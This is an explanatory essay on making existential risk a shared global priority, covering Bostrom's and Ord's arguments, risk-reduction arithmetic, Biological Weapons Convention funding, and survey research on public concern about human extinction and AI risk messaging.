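# Making existential risk a shared global priority: public concern, national interests and policy over centuries

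## What would it mean to make existential risk a global priority?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The plainest case would be an engineered virus that killed everyone. A permanent collapse of civilisation would also count, as would a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could end. People have worried seriously about human extinction since the first atomic bombs in 1945, and a small academic field has formed around the subject this century. Two of its best-known writers, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, argue that humanity should make reducing existential risk one of its highest priorities and keep it there for generations.

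A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Writers differ on how great the harm must be. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), about his book of the same name, Ord mentions a threshold of a single disaster that kills at least 10% of all people alive. The Black Death of the fourteenth century may have reached that threshold. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten worldwide, yet European civilisation did not collapse. The influenza of 1918 spread much further and killed a few percent of the world's people. Some hazards pose both global catastrophic and existential risks. Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, though he is unsure. That guess implies that most of the danger from nuclear weapons is of catastrophe short of extinction.

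### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills nearly everyone, because it also prevents the existence of everyone who might have lived afterwards. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills all of it. He expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far larger.

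Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a paper that appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013, turns this thought into a calculation. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century:

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

A policy that lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom gives much larger numbers for a future with space settlement or digital minds, but the argument doesn't need them, because the benefit on the conservative figure is already far greater than that of almost any ordinary good deed.

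From this Bostrom draws a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers the rule for actions motivated by impersonal concern for humankind, and he grants that there are other moral ends. He does not claim that a government should spend its whole budget on reducing existential risk.

His notion of catastrophe, however, is broader than many readers would expect. Besides extinction, he includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest feasible technological capability. Someone could care deeply about preventing extinction and be indifferent to stagnation. Any worldwide agreement would presumably have to start with preventing extinction and irreversible collapse, the goals that are most widely shared.

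### Ord's estimate and his three stages

Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for two or three thousand centuries, so the natural risk in any one century must be small. We have no comparably long record of surviving human-made dangers. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the matter typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%, though he adds that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. Ord estimates the risk at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020), and Holt's review of the book in The New York Review of Books (February 2021) gives a breakdown of his estimate.

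| Source of existential risk over the next 100 years | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence whose goals diverge from human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, including technologies not yet foreseen | 1 in 6 |

The one-in-six figure is Ord's own judgement, not a measurement. About four fifths of it comes from the top two rows of the table, where there are no past cases to count. Holt reads the AI figure as a 50% chance that machines surpass human intelligence this century, multiplied by a one-in-five chance that the result is disastrous. Ord publishes numbers anyway so that critics can correct them.

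Ord's plan for humanity has three stages. The first is existential security, which he defines as a state where existential risk "is low and stays low". According to the extracts in *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this requires dealing with the immediate dangers and, at the same time, building the institutions, habits and knowledge that will catch dangers nobody has yet thought of. The second is the Long Reflection, a period in which humanity, no longer in acute danger, works out what kind of future would be best. Only then would it set about achieving its potential, perhaps far beyond the Earth. The order matters politically because people who disagree completely about the ideal future can still agree to secure humanity's survival first and debate that future later.

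Ord also calls for a wide public conversation about humanity's long-term future, and his precedent is the Cold War. He writes in *The Precipice* that existential risk was a highly influential idea then, although people discussed it in terms of nuclear war, and that it roused concern "from the elite to the grass roots". The conversation faded when the Cold War ended. His example suggests that the public can care about existential risk, but that its concern may not last.

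### Why the time scale is centuries

The blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us* quotes Ord as expecting the test to run "over the next few centuries". A short calculation shows why one good decade, or even one good century, would not be enough.

If Ord's one in six risk per century never changed, humanity's chance of surviving one century would be 5/6, or 83%. Its chance of surviving ten would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, and its chance of surviving fifty would be roughly one in nine thousand. A lower constant risk would only delay the catastrophe. At 1% per century, Ord notes, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, a small fraction of the time it has already existed.

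Suppose instead that the risk starts at one in six and halves every century. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then

(1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/12) × (1 − 1/24) × … ≈ 0.70

Humanity can have a 70% chance of surviving infinitely many dangerous centuries if the risk halves each century, because the risks then add up to a finite amount. The infinite sum of one sixth, one twelfth, one twenty-fourth and so on is one third, so the total chance of catastrophe can't exceed a third. If the risk stayed constant, the sum would grow without limit and the chance of survival would shrink towards zero.

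The last column below shows what happens if humanity delays action, so that the risk stays at one in six for three centuries and begins to halve only in the fourth.

| Chance of surviving | Risk stays at 1 in 6 | Risk halves every century | Halving starts two centuries late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 centuries | 58% | 73% | 58% |
| 5 centuries | 40% | 71% | 51% |
| 10 centuries | 16% | 70% | 49% |
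| Indefinitely | 0% | 70% | 49% |

Waiting two centuries to start reducing the risk lowers the long-run chance of avoiding existential catastrophe by about 21 percentage points, and later efforts on the same schedule can't recover that loss. If the risk halves each century, most of the danger comes early, and little remains after five centuries. But the risk also has to stay low, because if people relax and it climbs back to one in six per century, they face the same odds as at the start.

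The halving is an illustration, and nobody knows whether it is achievable. Ord uses an example with a slower decline, in which the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, giving a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He thinks steady decline may be easier than it sounds, because an institution or a piece of knowledge that reduces risk now can go on reducing it later with no extra effort, and because the supply of dangerous new technologies may eventually run out. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk would also be enough if it were very small, such as one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. That is so far below Ord's estimate of the present risk that humanity would still need a long decline to reach it.

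### What a commitment would consist of

A government can make speeches about the survival of humanity and sign declarations without changing anything it does. A real commitment would have four parts.

To make existential risk a global priority, people and their governments would have to see it as their own concern and give it weight when it competes with other issues, which is a stronger condition than telling a pollster that extinction would be bad. Funding would have to reflect the size of the danger. Institutions would need the power to inspect, set rules and act against states or companies that break them. The public concern, funding and institutions would all have to last through changes of government and long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

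The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, is a good first case, partly because Toby Ord made its small budget famous. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview by 80,000 Hours, lists among the surprising facts in Ord's book that the treaty had just four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

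The staff figure was, if anything, too high. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports that member states decided only in 2022 to enlarge the Unit, the treaty's small secretariat, from three staff members to four. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of the Unit's officers and an intern working in the meeting's secretariat, so the present number is four or five. The restaurant comparison dates from 2020 and may no longer hold, because the states have since added a post and fifteen days of working-group meetings a year.

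In December 2024 the United States delegation put the yearly cost of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons at about 82 million euros and suggested that a lean counterpart for biological weapons might cost around half as much, or some 41 million euros, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024). The Biological Weapons Convention still struggles with members who pay their dues late, and outside help has been modest. According to *Voluntary contributions support BWC*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), the European Union has given over 14 million euros in voluntary support since 2006, an average of well under a million a year.

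The treaty's budget is a small part of what the world spends on protecting against engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours reports that a single private funder, Open Philanthropy, has paid out hundreds of millions of dollars through its biosecurity programme. The comparison with McDonald's is therefore better evidence of what states will give to a shared institution than of total spending.

Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity spent less than 0.001% of world output on preventing its own technology from destroying it, less than a hundredth of what it spent on ice cream. Counting spending on vaccines or clean energy would change that share considerably. Ord's first target was to match spending on ice cream, which would require at least a hundredfold increase. Lacey, in *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, an account of a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative,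 reports that Ord also suggested starting with 1% of global GDP. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so 1% would be more than $1 trillion, and over a thousand times the share in Ord's 2020 estimate. Lacey gives no calculation behind the 1%, so it is probably best read as an indication of scale.

Money alone would not settle the question of authority. The Convention has 189 member states, more than 94% of the world's countries, and fifty years of unbroken existence, so it does well on formal recognition and on persistence. It has no international organisation to carry it out. Its members take decisions by consensus, and at their meeting of December 2025 they could not agree on a programme of work or on rules of procedure. They adopted their final report on the first of the three days planned. A treaty can evidently last half a century and attract nearly every state on Earth while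 remaining weak, which is a reason to look at the four parts of a commitment separately. (Why states starve a body that would benefit all of them is a question about public goods and national interest.)

### Disputed odds and disputed duties

The main objection to making existential risk a global priority is that the case for it rests on probabilities nobody can check and on duties to future people that many reject.

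Estimates vary widely. In 1980 the astronomer Carl Sagan put the chance of extinction within a century at 60%. Ord says in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* that he thinks Martin Rees, a former Astronomer Royal of Britain, would go lower than one in six. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds little positive argument behind Ord's figures for pandemics. Bostrom's partial answer is that when an analysis puts the probability of a disaster extremely low, the chance that the analysis is seriously mistaken may be higher than that probability, and may account for most of the real risk. That seems right, and it should worry anyone who is confident that the risk is close to zero, but it doesn't establish that the risk is one in six.

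As for duties, Bostrom's calculation assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs, or on whether the person already exists. Many people deny this, arguing that someone who never exists loses nothing. Ord writes that he once took comfort in a similar thought. Holt, in The New York Review of Books, objects instead that the reasoning appears to demand ever greater sacrifices from people now alive, with no natural place to stop, because each step towards safety makes the next more valuable. If one century of civilisation has value V, then at a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity can expect about six more centuries, worth 6V. Halving the risk raises the value to 12V, and removing every human-made risk, leaving only the natural risk of one in 10,000, raises it to 10,000V. Holt's objection is to the theory, and he calls Ord's practical proposals eminently reasonable.

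There are other reasons to care about the future. In the interview *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin, 2017), Ord borrows Edmund Burke's picture of society as a partnership across generations, in which destroying the inheritance would betray those who built it. Holt prefers the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that much of what people do today, from cancer research to political reform, would lose its point if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths.

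The simplest reply counts only the people alive now, of whom there are more than eight billion. Even if a sceptic cuts Ord's estimate from one in six to one in a thousand, and counts only extinction within those people's lifetimes, the expected toll is about eight million deaths. Governments routinely spend money to prevent far smaller losses. On this view, the concern a state professes for its citizens is enough reason to take the danger seriously.

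I find nothing in the objection that defeats this reply, but the reply buys less than Bostrom's argument does.

If the case for reducing existential risk rests on the interests of people alive today, a disaster that kills 99% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone. The case therefore supports work against global catastrophes in general and gives extinction little special weight. It also gives people today hardly any reason to pay for safety ten centuries from now. It is a good argument for recognising and funding the priority now, but a weaker one for sustaining it over centuries, unless each generation accepts the same argument again on its own behalf.

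## How much do people care about human extinction?

Most people say that human extinction would be bad and that society should try to prevent it. Far fewer think it would be much worse than a disaster that killed most of humanity, and when people rank it against problems such as healthcare and poverty, they place it low. The evidence is recent and comes mostly from online surveys in Britain and the United States. ORI's *The End of the World*, the outline of a survey project that the US National Science Foundation is funding until 2028, calls the existing literature "scanty".

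### Parfit's question, put to the public

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Derek Parfit's prediction about how most people would compare the death of nearly everyone with extinction. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make recovery more believable, and his "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has attractions of its own.

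People first ranked these outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between nobody dying and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying.

Parfit's prediction was correct. Of 257 British respondents who saw this plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those (23%) thought the greater step was from 80% of people dying to everyone dying. The psychologists describe this minority as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

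The majority answer is right if we judge a catastrophe only by its death toll, because killing 80% of humanity takes four times as many lives as killing the remaining 20%. Parfit's view requires giving great weight to the people who would have lived later, or to the survival of humanity itself.

Other respondents saw altered versions of the question. Some read about catastrophes that struck zebras, on the theory that people would feel less for the individual victims and think more about the species. Some read that nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children. Others read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, which said that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, while extinction would mean no future at all. The rest read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

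| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Promise of a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Every altered version raised the share, although the American result for infertility narrowly missed statistical significance. The last column comes from only 71 people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and groups concerned with existential risk. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* suggests that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing it.

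They also suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view, partly because respondents who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold it. The altered questions only weakly support this. One version reminded respondents of Parfit's own reason and gave no opposing reason, yet only half the British respondents and two fifths of the Americans gave his answer. More respondents gave it when promised a splendid future, but few people expect one. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average respondent thought the future would be roughly as good as the present.

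Of those 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. The group averaged 6.0 on a seven-point scale of how strongly they felt it needs to be prevented. They also leaned towards funding work against extinction ahead of areas such as education, health care and social security, averaging 5.4 where the midpoint was 4. A later study that made people rank such issues one by one got a very different result.

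### Likely, but not likely enough

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how high people would rank extinction among society's problems, and why. They ran four studies in the United States and one in China, with 2,147 people in total. About two thirds of respondents in each country said extinction within a century would be bad, fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

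The researchers then asked how likely extinction was, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 185 | 143 |
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction this century | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance needed for the very highest priority | 30% | 40% |
| Share whose required chance exceeded their own estimate | 71% | 64% |

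The two countries' estimates may differ only by chance, and so may their thresholds. Two later American samples had lower median thresholds, of 20% and 22%, so the American median is perhaps best taken as 20–30%.

People neglect extinction even though they evidently think it is possible and that the risk can be reduced. The median American estimate of the risk is close to the 6% in a survey of 80 specialists, and 92% of the Americans said humanity could reduce it at least slightly. They saw governments as the most able to act and ordinary citizens as the least.

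Coleman and colleagues compare these answers with expected value, the chance of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, roughly five times the death toll of the Second World War, even without counting future generations. Many people who accept the 5% estimate still don't conclude that reducing the risk should be the top priority, perhaps because they think present suffering has a stronger claim. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine this possibility closely.

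The answers also depend heavily on what people are comparing. When the question mentioned extinction alone, 63% of the American respondents agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Yet 71% of the same sample gave figures implying that extinction was too unlikely to deserve that priority. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers.

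A different sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues. Extinction had the sixth-highest average ranking, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. People disagreed a good deal about where to put it, and the standard deviation of its rankings, a measure of spread, was 2.7 places. Rankings spread evenly over all eight places would have given 2.3, so people must have tended to put extinction near the top or the bottom. A committed minority seems to rank it high, while a larger group ranks it near the bottom.

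The reasons for worrying about extinction that Coleman and colleagues' respondents endorsed most strongly included the pain of those who would die, the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that lasts a shorter time. The public therefore gives Parfit's reasons some weight, even if they don't decide most people's answer to his question.

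### Reasoning barely moves people

If people set priorities by weighing the odds against the stakes, changing how they weigh them should change their priorities. Coleman and colleagues tested this twice.

In January 2023, researchers asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to imagine a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and to say how likely it would have to be to deserve the very highest priority. These participants then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. The researchers expected the comparison to lower the threshold for extinction, because humanity amounts to about eight thousand such cities. The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

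All participants then rated how they would divide limited resources between reducing extinction risk and each of five current issues, from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk). People who had thought about the city averaged 0.64 and the others 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Two months later, in a study of another 568 Americans, half took a 10–15 minute lesson on expected value. They learned to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences, with examples such as a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but still worth preparing for. The researchers told them to use this method in the questions that followed the lesson, and 85% of them got at least two of three practice problems right. The priorities of those who took the lesson scored −0.69, compared with −0.68 for those who didn't.

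The lesson did change one belief, but its designers wanted the opposite effect. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 12% among people who didn't take the lesson and 5% among those who did. As a result, 77% of those who took it gave estimates below their own thresholds, compared with 61% of those who didn't.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The January group that skipped the city exercise averaged +0.54, leaning towards prioritising extinction, while the March group that skipped the lesson averaged −0.68, leaning towards current issues. The March group estimated the likelihood of extinction before setting its priorities, and the January group estimated it afterwards. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but if the order of the questions explains the gap,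 people's priorities change quite easily, though not in response to arithmetic.

Part of the difficulty may be scope insensitivity, meaning that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. Each total below is the study's average amount per life multiplied by the number of lives saved.

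| British lives saved | Average amount per life | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | about £14,900 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £7 | about £76,000 |

People gave less than six times as much to save more than ten thousand times as many lives. The £100,000 limit made proportional spending impossible for the largest group, but it can't explain why spending wasn't proportional for the smaller ones. At the amount people gave to save one life, saving five would have cost about £66,000, well within the limit, and only two or three of the 25 people gave the maximum to any of the three smallest projects.

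The same people also read headlines about real people in danger while in a brain scanner. Activity in some brain regions rose with the amount of money at risk in a comparison task, but responses to British lives at risk declined as the number of lives grew. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler collected these data in 2019 from 25 people, mostly young adults, which is too small a sample to support firm conclusions on its own. Still, *Compassion Fade*, a paper on charitable giving, describes a similar earlier result, in which saving one life seemed less valuable against the background of a larger tragedy.

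Scope insensitivity has proved hard to correct. The exercise about the city of one million adapts a fundraising technique called unit asking, in which people decide how much to give one person before they consider a group. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* describes a later attempt to make the technique work for donations as "an unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity". Even correcting scope insensitivity completely would not lead people to Parfit's view, because someone who cared about every death equally would still consider the deaths of the first 80% of people a greater loss than the deaths of the last 20%.

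### What people think could end humanity

In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without giving them a list to choose from. Climate change was the most common answer (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). Only 9% named AI. When another group asked similar open questions, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

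This is nearly the reverse of Toby Ord's ordering, which puts AI first and nuclear war and climate change far below it. The comparison is rough, since naming a cause is different from giving it a probability. But a government that followed its voters would spend most on climate change and war rather than on the dangers Ord rates highest, which few voters think of first.

The answers also change with events. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked British adults to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people* reports that 38% chose nuclear war in the first survey, in 2016. The share was 43% in January 2022 and rose to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the shares for other causes hardly changed. It was 55% in 2023 and had reached about two thirds by January 2025, according to *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat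 of Extinction* by London CND, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament. A war can evidently raise concern within weeks and keep it high for several years, at least while the war continues.

People can be more concerned about a particular cause of extinction than about extinction itself, which makes little logical sense. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, the figure was 66%. A vivid cause apparently makes the outcome easier to worry about. The general question may therefore understate how much people would support action against a particular danger.

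Polls about when the end will come are harder to interpret. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 9–11% expected an extinction event in their lifetime. In the United States, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 people and found that a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. But "the end of the world" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a passage to paradise.

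These beliefs matter for policy, but in different ways. According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), a report on Billet's research, people who expected the world to end in their lifetime were more willing to take costly action against global risks, while those who thought the end was in God's hands were less willing.

Some of these beliefs may also be shallow. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said that the end was near. Few of them seem to have acted on that belief, for example by taking out large loans that they would never have to repay. The same caution should apply to poll respondents who say that preventing extinction must come before everything else.

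### Is public support strong or weak?

On an optimistic reading, the public already wants governments to do far more than they do. Coleman and colleagues asked the Americans in their first study what share of global income the world spends on reducing extinction risk and what share it should spend. The median answers were 2% and 11%. YouGov's 2023 survey found that 88% of British adults wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for nuclear threats, 87% for pandemics, 82% for climate change and 62% for meteorites.

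If this reading is right, governments could spend more without much resistance from voters, and voters' attitudes cannot be the main reason for neglect. Publicizing current spending should also strengthen support, because people greatly overestimate how much is spent. Their median guess of 2% is at least two thousand times Ord's 2020 estimate, though he defined such spending narrowly.

The pessimistic reading is that people approve of preventing extinction but give it little weight against other issues. The sixth place out of eight and the high thresholds for making extinction the top priority both support this. If this reading is right, support would shrink once a proposal came with a tax or a cut to something else. Candidates who promise to reduce existential risk would gain few votes, and ministers who neglect it would lose few. Concern would rise after a war or a pandemic, then give way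 to everyday issues.

The surveys best fit the view that both readings are true of the same people. The Americans who chose to spend 11% of global income did not have to say whose taxes would pay for it. They would probably welcome more spending, but there is little sign that many would insist on it.

However, an issue does not have to outrank healthcare to receive a budget. Car crashes came last in the American ranking, and transport second last, yet governments license drivers, set vehicle safety standards and spend heavily on roads. Low salience should not prevent a modest measure, such as a few more staff for the Biological Weapons Convention, because hardly any voters would notice the cost. It would make it much harder to spend 1% of world output, as Ord has suggested, or to restrict a profitable industry. Measures on that scale would face organised opposition, so a government would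 need voters who cared enough to support it.

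## What kinds of public talk change minds, and what can go wrong?

Most people already agree that extinction would be bad, so public talk about it needs to do more than persuade them of that. It can inform people about how large a danger is and what would reduce it. It can show people who worry privately that others worry too. It can also make the subject respectable, so that an official can raise it in a meeting without being dismissed as a crank.

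Public talk may influence officials even when it draws little public interest. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked that month, from a very low base, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero for two more years. Yet *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public arena handles risk, notes that the issue had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by November 2023. If the statement had an effect, it was probably more on officials than on the public.

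### Ord's single conversation

Toby Ord thinks existential risk is concrete enough to motivate people. He told the Future of Life Institute that a protest in New York's Central Park, then the largest in American history, opposed nuclear weapons because they could end humanity. He sees a similar fear of irrevocable loss behind the climate movement. He thinks both movements were already about existential risk, each focused on one kind.

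He wants to join them because concern about a single danger fades once that danger no longer seems pressing, as concern about nuclear weapons did after the Cold War. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that attention returned with climate change but again focused on one risk, with little thought about how risks compare or what might come next. A movement to safeguard humanity's whole future could take up new dangers before they became emergencies.

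Ord cites environmentalism as a precedent for such a change. In the 1950s hardly anyone treated the environment as a moral question. He says that within ten years of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, all but one of the English-speaking countries had a cabinet-level post for the environment. Bostrom also thinks the peace and environmental movements may broaden their concern to existential risk in general.

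The crowds in Ord's examples, however, were protesting against dangers they could picture. Americans told YouGov they were more concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race than about the human race ending in general, which suggests that a broader message would draw fewer people. The general idea of existential risk may be more useful to organisations, because a research institute or government office responsible for all such risks could keep its staff and budget when one of them dropped out of the news.

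### Testing messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI were most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But Seismic had already published research recommending that campaigners talk about everyday concerns, and the new survey tested that advice.

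On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States took part online. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. They saw each message about three times on average. This technique, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores about zero.

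| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Strongest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Strong, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Weak, largely because of one message | People aged 35–44 |
| Inequality | Weak | People aged 25–34 |
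| Existential risk | Weakest | People aged 18–24, who ranked it fourth of six |

In Trippenbach and colleagues' demographic breakdown, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but young adults preferred it to two other themes. Their claim in the summary that it did worst "across all demographics" is therefore slightly overstated.

The survey is good evidence about which of these 18 messages Americans found most compelling that week, but weaker evidence about what would mobilise them. It measured preferences rather than actions such as signing petitions. MaxDiff scores are also relative, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people, or none would. And three messages are a small sample for each theme. In the mental health group, one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real pulled down the average, while the other two together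 scored about zero.

The result for jobs needs careful interpretation because a message can do well in a survey because it concerns a real fear, yet lead people to retrain rather than contact their representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages failed. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. These effects are familiar from other fields, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of them in talk about AI. The survey gives some reason to doubt that fear of death is the main problem, since messages about weapons of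 mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. Extinction messages may fail more because they are vague than because the catastrophe they describe is so large.

However, vividness alone is not enough to make people act. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read personalised letters about climate change, written as if by someone living in the future. The letters stirred emotion but did not make readers do more about climate change, and a letter from the reader's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger.

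Longer engagement may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event in March 2026. The audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

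The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and people answered straight after the event, so the change may not have lasted. The share who agreed that the issue should be a global priority rose only to 96%, because 93% already agreed beforehand. Still, people's estimates of extinction risk rose after an evening of argument about one particular danger, at least among newcomers, whereas a short lesson on expected value lowered them in the experiment by Coleman and colleagues.

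None of these studies tested whether it matters who delivers the warning, but it probably does. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research dating back to the 1940s that found voters take their views largely from opinion leaders in their own communities. If the same holds for extinction, a warning from a trusted local doctor or minister might persuade people more than a better-worded one from a distant expert.

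### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

For *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), Jamie Elsey and David Moss polled 2,407 American adults in the days after the Center for AI Safety released its statement. They estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but also that 68% worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all. Evidently, many people agree with the statement without worrying much about AI from day to day.

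In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a Rethink Priorities follow-up from the same year, Moss and a colleague sorted the reasons given by 342 Americans who rejected the statement. The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups said that humans would stay in control (9%), that AI brought benefits (9%) or that AI was incapable of such harm (5%). Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Some people gave more than one reason.

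Many of those who put other problems first objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. The comparison shows how serious the signatories think the danger is, but it can also lead readers to rank AI against threats that have already killed people. Someone can rank AI below those threats and still want strict rules for AI companies. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%), and many respondents named climate change.

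People who answered "not yet" often thought AI's current limits were reason enough not to worry. They needed to hear how long preparation takes. Others held beliefs that a short explanation might address. For example, one person asked why nobody could simply switch off the computer running a dangerous AI.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest, since the share of people who say "not yet" presumably depends on what AI can do when they are asked. Moss also cautions that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions, so answering an objection might not change anyone's mind.

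### Near harms or extinction?

If talk about jobs and children moves more people than talk about extinction, campaigners have to decide whether to lead with jobs and children. Doing so may gain them a larger movement but win policies that do nothing about the danger that worries them most.

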